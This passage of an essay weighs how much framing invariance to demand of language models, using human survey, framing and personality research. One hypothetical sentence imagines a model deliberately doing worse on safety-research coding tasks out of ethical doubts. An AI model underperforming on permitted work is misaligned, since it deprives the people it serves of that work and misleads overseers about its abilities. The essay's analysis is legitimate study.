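If speakers choosing between "A" and "B" are more likely to say "A" when *C* is true than when it is false, then *C* is more probable after "A" than after "B". Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage and conclude that the usual invariance principle is too strong. Rationality requires the same decision only when descriptions are *information equivalent*, which means that the speaker's choice between them gives the listener no information relevant to the decision.

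Leakage may explain some classic framing effects. People rate ground beef more highly when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an explanation in which "75% lean" implies that beef is usually less lean, and "25% fat" implies that it is usually less fatty. Shoppers who draw these inferences have a reason to prefer the beef labeled "75% lean". In a review, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) treat framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information.

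This defence has limits. Sher and McKenzie say it is less clear whether leakage matters when people choose between a sure thing and a gamble, as in the disease problem. It is also hard to imagine what a model could reasonably infer from "(A)" rather than "Case 1". But models learn from text that people wrote, so they may well learn what a choice of words tends to imply. If a model takes "half empty" as a hint that the glass used to be full, it is using language competently, and a test demanding full invariance would penalise it.

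Experimenters could separate reasonable framing effects from the rest by telling the reader that a coin toss decided the wording. "A" would then be equally likely whether or not *C* was true, so the wording would carry no information about *C*. If the reader understood and believed the instruction but still showed a framing effect, leakage could not explain it.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further, arguing that it can be rational to value an outcome differently under two descriptions even when one knows they describe the same outcome. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek king who sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail. Agamemnon would rather follow the will of the goddess Artemis than fail his fleet, and would rather fail his fleet than murder his daughter, but he knows that following Artemis means killing her. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs,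 and perspectives*, reply that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. On their view, Agamemnon could value one aspect of the sacrifice and hate another without ranking the sacrifice itself both above and below failing his fleet.

Even if Bermúdez is right, his argument excuses few of the framing effects that researchers find in models. Agamemnon has both descriptions in mind and is torn between them, but a model given each wording in a separate conversation cannot detect that the two describe the same thing.

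A framing can also change what a task appears to be for. Suppose a model did worse on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as capabilities research because it had ethical doubts about the safety work. Its sensitivity to framing would then show that it has a disposition, not that it lacks one.

### Where the parity argument can fail

This argument applies to a model's framing effects only if they match human ones in kind and size. Researchers would have to measure whether the sizes match, and the answer could differ between models and tasks. If a rewording shifts people's answers by ten points and a model's by sixty, the same standard allows only an effect of about ten points.

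A match in kind is harder to establish, because it depends on which features of human belief are essential to belief. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If that discomfort is essential to belief, a system without feelings can't believe anything. But if making simple assertions or choosing according to context is enough for belief, then chess computers have beliefs. The same difficulty arises with framing. A defender might say that reversing a preference because of an option's label is the same kind of error as reversing it because of a word like "die", since both are responses to something irrelevant. A critic could answer that people respond to "die" because they care about death, but nobody cares about the label.

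Another objection is that human dispositions have independent support, including decades of measurement that this kind of switching has not overturned. This is correct, but it doesn't refute the parity argument. Suppose that before testing, the odds that a certain person has a preference are 1,000 to 1, and the odds that a certain model has it are even. Suppose also that a framing effect of a given size is half as likely in something that has the preference as in something that lacks it. Observing the effect then halves the odds, to 500 to 1 for the person and 1 to 2 for the model. The effect is equally strong evidence against the preference in both cases, and we end up confident about the person and doubtful about the model because of our prior beliefs.

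A critic can still dispute the assumption that the effect of wording is equally informative about people and models. We know roughly how much wording sways people who have preferences, because we have many such people to study. Applying the same figure to a model assumes that its preferences, if it had any, would be about as easy to sway. Someone might expect a machine that never gets tired or bored to be steadier, in which case switching answers would be stronger evidence against its having preferences. But models learn from human writing and reproduce some human biases, so their preferences might be swayed in similar ways. I think this objection is the most promising argument for a stricter standard, but it needs evidence about how dispositions work in models, which observing that they switch answers doesn't provide.

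### What parity does not show

The parity argument removes one reason for denying that models have beliefs, but it gives no reason to think they do. Tossing a coin also produces different answers to the same question, and human inconsistency is no reason to think the coin has beliefs. Cappelen and Dever similarly exclude ELIZA, an early chatbot, because its abilities were too narrow and inflexible.

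*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) draws a useful distinction between being *irrational* and being *arational*. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they break norms of rationality that apply to them. A toaster is arational because those norms don't apply to it. A model that gives contradictory answers to equivalent questions could be either. Given the parity argument, critics can't just assume that the model is arational, but the contradiction doesn't show that it is irrational.

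To decide between these, Hofweber and colleagues look at what a model's internal states are supposed to do. Being false is a defect in a belief but not in a daydream. They argue that a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, even if it represents the world, because its internal states succeed whenever they help to predict the text, whether or not they are true. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change this by making truth part of what those states are for. Their argument gives a reason to think that some models have beliefs, and it depends on how a model was trained, not on how often it changes its answers.

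Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, looks for positive reasons in behaviour instead. He argues that the word "belief" needs fewer caveats as the systems built on language models become more sophisticated. A bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. On his view, two systems built on the same model could differ in how well the word "belief" fits them, even if rewording a question changed their answers by the same amount.

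## The case for letting the model's use set the standard

A hospital choosing a language model to answer patients' questions needs to know whether two patients with the same illness will get different advice because their leaflets used different words. On the use-based view, how much framing invariance to demand depends on the model's job, whatever one thinks of its mind.

Suppose that 90 of 100 patients survive a treatment and 10 die, and that 80% of people would accept it after reading the survival rate but only 50% after reading the mortality rate. Model A recommends the treatment in 65% of runs under either wording. Model B recommends it as often as people would accept it, in 80% of runs when given the survival rate and 50% when given the mortality rate. Although the numbers are invented, the example shows that neither model is better for every purpose.

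### One treatment, three uses

An adviser should give equivalent cases the same answer, so model B is unsuitable. Model A passes the framing test but is still a poor adviser, because two patients with identical questions would get opposite advice about 46% of the time (2 × 0.65 × 0.35). An adviser needs low noise as well as framing invariance. The same is true of a model that judges cases, such as insurance claims.

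Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, measured both the effect of framing and the inconsistency that occurs without it. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment in positive or negative terms, for example "How effective is X for Y?" or "How ineffective is X for Y?" Another model then classified which way each response said the evidence pointed. Two responses to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% when one question was positive and the other negative. A developer who removed only this framing effect of about four percentage points would leave most of the inconsistency in place, because responses disagreed in nearly a quarter of pairs even when the wording was identical.

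Some of the pairs were also not equivalent. In one version the patient reports that a friend did well on the treatment, and in the other that it didn't work for the friend. A friend's experience is weak evidence next to clinical trials, but the two versions still give different information. The drop was larger in longer conversations, at 7.7 points, but the patient in those conversations also kept pressing a conclusion, so the figures partly measure resistance to persuasion.

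Researchers also use models as simulated survey participants, to try out questionnaires or explore how a population might respond. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) argues that an accurate simulation has to reproduce human biases too. Model B is the better choice for this purpose. A health service that used model A to compare two leaflets would wrongly conclude that the wording made no difference to its patients.

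Matching the average shift may not be enough, however. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, set out three things a simulated sample might need to get right:

- the answers of particular individuals;
- the overall spread of answers;
- relationships within the data, such as differences between age groups.

They do not combine these into one score, because a sample can do well on one and badly on another. When they had four models answer a European survey about AI using real respondents' profiles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted individuals best, but other models sometimes matched the spread of answers more closely. A sample could also reproduce the 30-point framing gap but attribute it to the wrong people, for instance to the old when it is the young who switch. This error would matter to someone writing a leaflet for pensioners, even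 if it wouldn't affect someone who wants the average.

The third use is testing the model's own values, such as how it weighs a risk of death against a cure. The tester needs to know the model's stance, meaning its position once the effects of wording and format are balanced out. The tester can still find this if the framing effect is regular. Suppose model B recommends one treatment in 80% of runs under the survival wording and 50% under the mortality wording, and a second, riskier treatment in 60% and 30%. The wording shifts both treatments by 30 points, and the model prefers the first by 20 points either way. But if the figures for the second treatment were 40% and 70%, the model's preference would depend on the wording, and averaging across the wordings would hide this. A test of values can therefore tolerate a large framing effect, provided that it doesn't reverse the comparisons the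 tester cares about.

### When one model has several jobs

Companies sell the same model for all these purposes, so the standard has to apply to a model together with its instructions. This would be easy if a model could switch between consistent advice and realistic imitation on request, but the evidence on whether models can do so is mixed.

Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *To Mask or to Mirror*, had 748 people work in groups of four and elect a leader for a survival task. When names and genders were visible, the groups chose men 64% of the time, and there was a 15% gap in performance between the elected leader and the best candidate. The researchers then gave the participants' profiles to small models from three companies and had the models vote in the participants' place. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to elect the same leaders as the people and reproduced the gap. Claude Haiku 3.5 matched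 the people less well but chose better leaders, with a gap of only 2%. Gemini was therefore the better model for simulating the groups, although Claude would have given them better advice on whom to elect. The same conflict between matching people's choices and making good ones arises with framing effects, though gender bias in an election isn't itself a framing effect.

Training may also make models better at one of these jobs and worse at the other. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, found that training a model to follow instructions improved its simulations where people mostly agree and made them worse where people are most divided. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) found that GPT-5's judgments of games were closer to optimal play than its predecessor o3's, but further from people's. It was also harder to get GPT-5 to act like a novice.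 Both models are now old, but a developer who trains away framing effects for the sake of patients could make the model less useful to psychologists in the same way.

Telling the model which bias to show may help. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), models told to act like humans, with no mention of biases, mostly failed to match how mental load interacted with people's biases. More explicit prompts brought them closer. But most simulations are meant to predict what nobody has measured yet, and a researcher who must describe a bias in advance learns little from seeing it appear.

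### Why ask more of an adviser?

The most obvious reason is scale. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message, and concludes that the model's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". The passage is about requests that a few people might misuse, but the point also applies to wording. If a phrase on a popular leaflet makes a model more likely to recommend the wrong treatment, it may do so for everyone who copies it into a chat.

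If a thousand doctors and one model are all wrong in 10% of cases, they harm the same number of patients on average, so scale alone doesn't make the model worse than the doctors it replaces. But the model's errors are shared, which makes a second opinion from it less useful. When two doctors each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1% of cases. A patient who puts the same misleading wording to the same model twice may get the same mistake again. Doctors' errors aren't fully independent either, since the same wording sways many of them in the same direction, but patients can at least find one who reasons differently.

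Shared errors are also easier to fix. Retraining a thousand doctors to ignore the difference between survival and mortality rates would be slow and probably wouldn't work well, whereas a developer can correct one model and help all its users. This is a good reason to hold models to a higher standard even if their error rate is no worse than ours.

Another reason is that users usually can't tell when the wording of their question has changed the answer. A patient who asks about mortality won't know that asking about survival would have produced different advice, unless they think to try both, so someone else has to test for the effect. The same is true of patients who see a human doctor, so this is a reason to be strict with advisers in general.

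We do ask more of people in professional roles. *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, is about "variability in judgments that should be identical", as Harvard Law School's page on the book puts it. In one study of criminal judges, according to Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book, the average sentence was seven years, but the difference between two randomly chosen judges was 3.5 years. People criticize this as a failure in how judges do their job, because a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge is free that day, but they don't take it to mean that judges have no views about crime.

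In the book, "noise" also covers disagreement between different people. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* explains three types of noise. Level noise is a difference in average severity between judges, pattern noise is a difference in how they respond to particular cases, and occasion noise is one person's inconsistency, as when a radiologist reads the same scan differently on different days. If every court used one model, the first two types would disappear, but any bias in the model would affect every defendant. Framing effects would remain, and they would look like occasion noise to anyone who didn't notice that the case files were worded differently.

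Under the use-based view, we can hold a medical model to the standard we already set for doctors, even though doctors often fall short of it, so models don't have to be a special case. In practice the standard for models may end up stricter, because we can easily test a model, but not a doctor, on thousands of pairs of questions.

### Checking answers when nobody knows the right one

Consistency matters more when we can't check a model's answers directly. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) propose testing models on questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows them. For example, two paraphrases of a forecasting question must have the same probability, so if a model gives them different ones, at least one is wrong.

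With yes-or-no questions, this gives a minimum error rate. Suppose a model contradicts itself on a share *d* of equivalent pairs. Each contradictory pair contains exactly one wrong answer out of two, so

error rate ≥ *d* / 2.

If a model contradicts itself on 28% of question pairs, at least 14% of its answers are wrong, because one answer in each contradictory pair must be false. The contradiction rate doesn't set a maximum, since a model can give the same wrong answer to both versions of a question. The minimum applies only to questions of fact, such as whether a treatment lowers mortality. Whether a 10% risk of death is worth taking may depend on what the patient wants, so contradictory answers to that question show that the advice is arbitrary, not that half of it is false.

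Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for forecasts on 104 questions, each in several paraphrases. Its highest and lowest probabilities differed by more than 20 percentage points on 12.5% of the questions, and the figure for GPT-3.5-turbo was 30.8%. Noise explained less than a fifth of these large gaps. They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused bail to a suspect but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. We can tell that the model made a mistake in these cases without knowing the right decision in any of them. These models are now old, but the method works on new ones too.

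Their chess results show why perfect invariance would be too much to ask even of an expert system. Rotating a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning. Yet the program Leela Chess Zero changed its evaluation by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, and it still plays far better than any human. Whether a failure rate like that is acceptable elsewhere depends on how much harm a failure does, and failures do much more harm in cancer care than in chess.

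Passing these checks indicates competence only up to a point. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, with correlations above 0.9 for some checks and little relationship for others. But a system they built to make its own forecasts consistent improved only on the checks it had been optimised for, and its forecasts became no more accurate.

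The link is weaker in philosophy, where answer keys are scarcest. Caspar Oesterheld, in a preliminary experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, had models rate critiques on conceptual topics and then rate reworded versions of the same critiques. If *X* and *Y* are a model's ratings of the two versions, the measure of inconsistency was

(E[*X*] − E[*Y*])² / Var(all ratings),

averaged over the pairs. Without the division, a model could get a perfect score by giving every critique the same rating. Across 32 models, inconsistency had a correlation of 0.38 with errors in judging the critiques, or 0.19 with the inclusion of one extreme outlier. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent. A correlation of 0.38 means that one measure accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other, so consistency is a poor substitute for knowing whether the judgments are any good.

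A consistency check is therefore most useful for identifying bad advisers, since a model can pass it and still give bad advice. Training a model to pass could even do harm. A careful user can tell from contradictory answers that something is wrong, but loses that sign if the model becomes consistent without becoming more accurate.

### Is removing the bias an improvement?

In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) question whether developers should remove these biases. They object to the assumptions that cognitive biases do people no good and that a model without them would be neutral.

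On the first, they argue that a bias can be a "context-specific adaptation" as well as an error. Their example uses the same survival and mortality rates. A physician may describe a treatment positively or negatively depending on the medical alternatives, which helps the patient decide.

This is a good defence of choosing words carefully, but not of an adviser whose own judgment changes with the words. The physician in the example can tell a frightened patient that "90% survive" while knowing that 10% die, and would presumably recommend the same treatment either way. The patient may also be right to take the positive wording as a hint that the treatment compares well with the alternatives. A model that has the trial results needs such hints much less.

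A bias that helps people will not necessarily help a model that advises them. Mental shortcuts are useful to people partly because they have limited time and attention. Models have different limits, and they may have picked up the bias for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that models imitate biased behaviour even when the text they learned from explicitly calls it a bias, so research papers warning about a bias may help to spread it. If so, finding a human bias in a model is no evidence that the bias is useful there. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) acknowledges the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that biases can help people in complex or uncertain situations, but replies that relying on faulty information is equally harmful whether it comes from a person or a machine.

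Dentella and colleagues make a stronger argument about neutrality. A model that always recommends the treatment and one that never does are both perfectly invariant. Invariance doesn't settle which is right, so somebody has to choose. They give the example of a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians unless it turns and hits one. Neither turning nor staying on course because of a bias toward inaction is neutral. They also worry that calling a model free of bias will encourage people to trust it too much, which is dangerous if the model is consistently wrong.

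But the need to choose an answer doesn't justify letting the wording determine it. A developer who is unsure how cautious a medical model should be could have it state both rates and ask how the patient feels about the risk. Its advice would then vary with the patient's values, as it should, rather than with the leaflet's wording.

Dentella and colleagues suggest that developers could keep a bias if it works well in the real world, and stress that this will vary with the context. Their position is close to the use-based view. The 30-point gap works well in a model that simulates patients, because real patients have it, but badly in a model that advises those patients.

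## How people keep stable dispositions despite framing effects

The case for an equal standard assumes that framing effects in people are substantial, and that people have beliefs, preferences and traits despite them. Researchers have measured the effects for decades. There has been much more controversy over whether these dispositions survive framing effects, and in some cases they do not.

The way a question is asked can change people's answers even when the fact they are reporting stays the same. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an experiment in which interviewers asked whether a family's income was more than each of a series of amounts. When the amounts started at $5,000 and rose until the respondent said no, 37.5% of respondents reported an income of $15,000 or more. When the amounts started at $25,000 and fell until the respondent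 said yes, 63.7% did. This difference is as large as many framing effects on preferences, but the families still had definite incomes, so a framing effect of this size does not by itself show that people lack stable preferences.

Attitudes are harder to verify than income, which a researcher can check against a payslip. To show that someone has an attitude, the researcher has to look for a pattern in their answers and actions.

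### How large are the human effects?

Researchers often report the size of an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, Kühberger (2023) roughly equates a *d* of 0.60 with a rise from 36% to 64% in a yes-or-no outcome.

Kühberger's first meta-analysis, in 1998, pooled more than 100 studies with about 30,000 participants and found an average *d* of 0.31. In 2018, he and Steiger repeated and extended it, corrected for publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish only significant results), and got an estimate of 0.52. Such corrections usually lower an estimate, and Kühberger calls the increase somewhat surprising.

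Studies that report every result, significant or not, are better evidence. In the largest of the early replication projects, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, gave the same short experiments to 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them American. On the disease problem they found a *d* of 0.60, about half of the 1.13 they calculated for the 1981 experiment. The effect hardly varied in size between samples. According to Kühberger, a later survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found almost the same effect size.

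The 50-point framing gap from 1981 is too high a baseline. Across more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem, 63% of people chose the sure gain and 41% chose the sure loss, a gap of 22 points. Another project varied the numbers, the layout and what was at stake, from human lives to acres of crops, and found an average gap of about 26 points.

The effect also depends on details of the task. In the 2018 meta-analysis, effect sizes for subgroups of studies ranged from 0.16 to 0.91. When one experimenter described the sure option as 200 people saved and 400 dead, the framing effect disappeared, though it isn't clear whether this was because readers saw both words or both numbers. Framing has a much weaker effect in persuasive messages, such as those urging cancer screening, with a *d* of about 0.10 in some reviews. McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments on moral judgements and found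 a *d* of 0.50 when different people saw the two versions, along with some evidence of publication bias.

Klein and colleagues also tested anchoring and other effects of how a question is put:

| What the researchers changed | Cohen's *d* | Samples with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor before estimating daily births in the US | 2.42 | 100% |
| Anchor before estimating the height of Mount Everest | 2.23 | 100% |
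| Anchor before estimating the population of Chicago | 1.79 | 100% |
| Anchor before estimating the distance from San Francisco to New York | 1.17 | 100% |
| Gain or loss wording in the disease problem | 0.60 | 86% |
| Range of answer options for hours of television | 0.49 | 67% |
| Order of two questions about foreign reporters | 0.30 | 36% |

The anchors, which were clearly too high or too low, moved people's estimates far more than gain and loss wording moved their choices. Klein and colleagues suggest that the anchoring effects varied in size partly because some samples knew more about Everest or Chicago than others. Someone who knows the height of Everest has no reason to be swayed by an anchor, so a large effect suggests that most people were making up an estimate on the spot.

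The television question shows that response format affects people's answers too. One group chose from options running from "up to half an hour" a day to more than two and a half hours. The other group's lowest option was "up to two and a half hours", and more of them reported watching for longer than that. People seem to take the middle of the scale as a hint about what is normal. But the order of the options matters little to people when the options are simple. In four experiments that Kalton and Schuman describe, reading an option out first raised its share of answers by at most about two percentage points.

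### Forbidding and not allowing

Survey researchers have known since 1941 that people are more willing to say the government should "not allow" something than that it should "forbid" it. Donald Rugg asked half of a sample of Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues report that 62% would not allow the speeches and 46% would forbid them, while Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* gives 75% and 54%. The figures are consistent if about a sixth of each group had no opinion and Frankovic's percentages exclude them.

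Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s for their book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), and others have found the difference on other subjects. In a 1989 American survey, 32% said the law should not allow marriages between black and white people, but only 19% said it should forbid them. The difference doesn't always appear. In another experiment that year, 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it.

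Klein and colleagues report a *d* of 1.96 for this effect, which would be a gap of about 70 points by Kühberger's conversion, far larger than in any of the surveys. This may be because the calculation compared the rates of "yes" answers to the two questions. A consistent supporter of free speech says yes to "allow" and no to "forbid", so that comparison would show a huge gap even if nobody was inconsistent. The surveys' gaps of up to about 20 points are a safer human baseline.

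### Question order

Changing the order of questions can also change people's answers by about ten percentage points. In a December 2008 poll described in *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, 88% of Americans who had just rated President George W. Bush's performance said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going, compared with 78% of those who had not. Often the order makes no difference, even for questions on closely related subjects. In two cases where it did, one about abortion and one about driving standards, Kalton and Schuman report that answers to the more specific question were the same whether it came first or second.

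The broadest test comes from Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, who analysed 70 national surveys with between 651 and 3,006 participants each. They were looking for a regularity, which they call the QQ equality, in how people answer two yes-or-no questions, *A* and *B*. If the equality holds, then

P(yes to both) + P(no to both)

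is the same whichever question comes first. Suppose that when *A* comes first, 50% say yes to both, 20% say no to both, 10% say yes only to *A* and 20% say yes only to *B*. When *B* comes first, the figures might be 55%, 15%, 8% and 22%. Support for *A* has risen from 60% to 63% and support for *B* from 70% to 77%, but the share giving the same answer to both questions is still 70%.

The surveys strongly supported the equality. Inside Science reports that it held whenever the two questions came one after the other, and failed in a survey that put a third question between them. People's answers changed, but something about the relationship between the two opinions stayed the same, at least for the population as a whole.

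Wang and colleagues derived the equality from a model that uses mathematics from quantum physics. In models of this kind, a person may have no definite attitude until someone asks, and giving an answer changes the state that produces the next one. The model also predicts that people will repeat an answer if the same question comes again immediately, but may change it if they answer a certain kind of related question in between. In *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, Busemeyer and Wang (2017) tested this prediction on 325 people and reported that the results supported the model.

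If these models are right, some attitudes are partly created by the questions that measure them. But the equality is weak evidence for that. *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* (2013) points out that answers satisfying it can be explained without quantum notions. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2015) derives further predictions from the simplest versions of the model and finds that most existing data contradict them. More complicated versions may still fit the data, but they are harder to test.

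### A moved average and a broken ranking

None of these percentages says whether individual people keep their dispositions when the wording changes. Imagine five people who rate their support for a policy from 0 to 10, first under one wording and later under another:

| Person | First wording | Second wording, everyone rises by two | Second wording, ranking breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 7 |
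| Ben | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Cara | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Dev | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Ella | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Average | 5.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

In the third column, the new wording raises every score by two points. All five people change their answers, so all five fail a test of framing invariance. But Ella still supports the policy most and Ana least, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is exactly 1. Anyone who knows the first scores and the size of the shift can predict the second scores.

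The last column contains the same five numbers as the third, but they belong to different people. Ella has gone from the strongest supporter to the second weakest. The correlation with the first wording is only 0.04, so scores under one wording are almost useless for predicting scores under the other. If other wordings scrambled the ranking this much, there would be little reason to think the questions were measuring attitudes these people held about the policy.

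Most framing experiments can't distinguish these cases because each participant sees only one version. The results give only the average and spread for each wording, which are identical in the last two columns, so Cohen's *d* is identical too. A large *d* therefore shows that wording matters, but not whether it changed anyone's position relative to others.

The disease problem leaves the same uncertainty. If 63% choose the sure option under one wording and 41% under the other, anywhere from 22% to 96% of people might change their choice. At the low end, most people would have fairly firm attitudes to risk, and at the high end almost nobody would.

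Researchers can write the difference between the two cases as a simple model. Person *i*'s answer under wording *w* is

*x*ᵢᵥᵥ = *t*ᵢ + *f*ᵥᵥ + *g*ᵢᵥᵥ + *e*,

where *t* is the person's attitude, *f* is the shift that the wording causes in everybody, *g* is the extra shift it causes in this person, and *e* is noise. The common shift *f* moves the average and leaves the ranking alone. Only *g* and *e* can break the ranking, and they do so when they are large compared with the differences in attitude between people.

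Asking the same question many times averages out *e*, but both effects of the wording remain. To reduce *g*, a researcher has to average answers across different wordings. Suppose the variances of *t*, *g* and *e* are 4, 1 and 3. If people answer each of two wordings once, their answers will correlate at 4/8, or 0.5. If the researcher repeats each wording often enough to remove the noise, the correlation rises to 4/5, or 0.8, and more repetition won't raise it further.

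### Do "forbid" and "allow" measure the same attitude?

Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, used a correlational design, instead of comparing averages alone, to test whether questions with "forbid" and questions with "allow" measure the same underlying attitude. They did in both experiments, one about environmental issues and the other about ethnic groups. The verbs changed how people expressed that attitude on the answer scale.

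A yes-or-no question illustrates this. Suppose the first column of scores now shows how strongly the five people oppose a certain kind of speech. They refuse to allow it if their opposition is at least 5, but agree to forbid it only if it is at least 7, because "forbid" sounds harsher. Cara, Dev and Ella would not allow the speech, but only Dev and Ella would forbid it. Opposition appears to fall from 60% to 40% although nobody's attitude has changed.

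Only Cara gives inconsistent answers, from which we can infer that she is near the middle. In this example, whether a change of wording makes people switch depends on how strong their attitudes are. Frankovic mentions a different explanation, that people without strong views decline to endorse either statement, and Holleman also discusses the role indifferent respondents may play. Both explanations can be true, since some people in the middle may have a moderate view and others none.

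### The person-situation debate

Psychologists had a similar argument about personality. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that traits predict behaviour much less well than most psychologists supposed. The correlation between a questionnaire score and what a person did, or between behaviour in one situation and in another, rarely exceeded about 0.30, which accounts for only 9% of the variation in behaviour. If the situation explains most of what someone does, one might conclude that traits such as honesty or friendliness exist mainly in observers' perceptions. The stricter view of language models relies on much the same reasoning, with wording in place of the situation.

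Seymour Epstein argued in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that psychologists should try to predict people's average behaviour rather than single acts. He had people record their feelings and behaviour every day. What someone did on one day was a poor guide to what they did on another, but averages over about two weeks often had correlations above 0.8 with each other.

This is what we should expect if each day reflects a stable disposition mixed with a lot of other influences. If single observations correlate at *r*, then averages of *k* observations correlate at

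*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If a person's behavior on single days correlates at *r* = 0.30, averages over five days should correlate at 0.68, and averages over fourteen days at 0.86. A correlation of 0.30 can therefore reflect a very stable disposition, although it is of little help in predicting what somebody will do on a particular day.

Mischel reasonably objected that averaging over days may show only that people behave consistently in the same recurring situations. In work with Philip Peake in the early 1980s, he argued that a student who arrives on time for class one week will probably do so the next, but that this punctuality predicts much less about whether the student takes careful notes. Epstein had shown that behaviour is stable over time, but critics wanted evidence that it is consistent across situations. The equivalent mistake with framing would be to pose the disease problem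 in terms of deaths a hundred times, get the same answer each time, and conclude that wording doesn't matter.

Mischel later described personality partly as a set of stable links between situations and behaviour. Two children may be equally aggressive on average, but one is aggressive when other children tease him and not when an adult warns him, while the other shows the opposite pattern. Someone who reliably chooses the safe option when outcomes are described as lives saved, and reliably gambles when they are described as deaths, has a disposition of this kind. Calling them cautious would be inaccurate, but we could predict their choices well from the wording.

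The debate left psychologists with a fairly modest idea of a trait, as a tendency that shows up in averages and leaves much behaviour unexplained. Few now think that a trait has to produce the same behaviour in every situation, or that low correlations between single acts show that traits don't exist.

### How stable is a person's attitude to risk?

The disease problem seems to measure a disposition called risk preference, which is a person's willingness to take risks. In 2017, Renato Frey and colleagues gave the same people 39 measures of it. Participants reported how willing they were to take risks and how often they did risky things, and they completed behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries.

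The measures of risk preference agreed poorly. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* reports average correlations of 0.08 to 0.20 between measures of the same type and 0.03 to 0.13 between measures of different types. On this evidence alone, someone could reasonably conclude that people have no general attitude to risk.

But Frey and colleagues also found a general factor, a single quantity inferred from what the measures have in common. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that it captured 61% of the variation their statistical model explained. Seven narrower factors, for areas such as health, money and traffic, captured the rest. The general factor was more stable over time than any of the behavioural tasks. When about a hundred of the participants repeated the measures six months later, their scores on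 it correlated at 0.85 with their earlier scores, as *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components* also reports.

Measures that barely agree can still produce a stable factor, as Epstein's arithmetic shows. If 39 measures correlate at only 0.10 on average, the formula above gives their combined score a reliability of 0.81. Frey and colleagues used a more elaborate model than a simple average, but the principle is the same.

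Later work also finds a contrast between what people say about themselves and what they do in the laboratory. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures*, which covers 358 measures, found that people's reports of their willingness to take risks, and of how often they took them, were almost as stable over time as the main personality traits. Behavioural tasks were considerably less stable. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that self-reported risk preference had a small but consistent relationship with memory and skill with numbers. For behavioural tasks, the relationship varied from task to task, partly because the tasks presented the choices in different ways.

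The disease problem asks for a single choice between a sure thing and a gamble, so it is much more like a behavioural task than a self-report. A person's answer would be a poor measure of their general attitude to risk even if the wording had no effect. So when people switch answers between the two versions, this is weak evidence about whether they have such an attitude.

People's self-reports may be consistent because they have a settled picture of themselves, whether or not they act that way. Reports of how often someone smokes or speeds are closer to behaviour and are also stable, but they still depend on what the person remembers and is willing to admit. There is good evidence that people differ from one another in lasting ways that they can report, but weaker evidence that a single attitude to risk governs what they do when faced with a gamble.

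### Is resistance to framing a trait?

Some people may be generally less sensitive to wording than others. In 2007, Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff published a test of adult decision-making that includes a measure of resistance to framing. Unlike the classic experiments, this measure gives each person both versions of a problem, separated by other tasks. People answer fourteen such pairs on a six-point scale, and the smaller the average difference between the two ratings in each pair, the higher their score.

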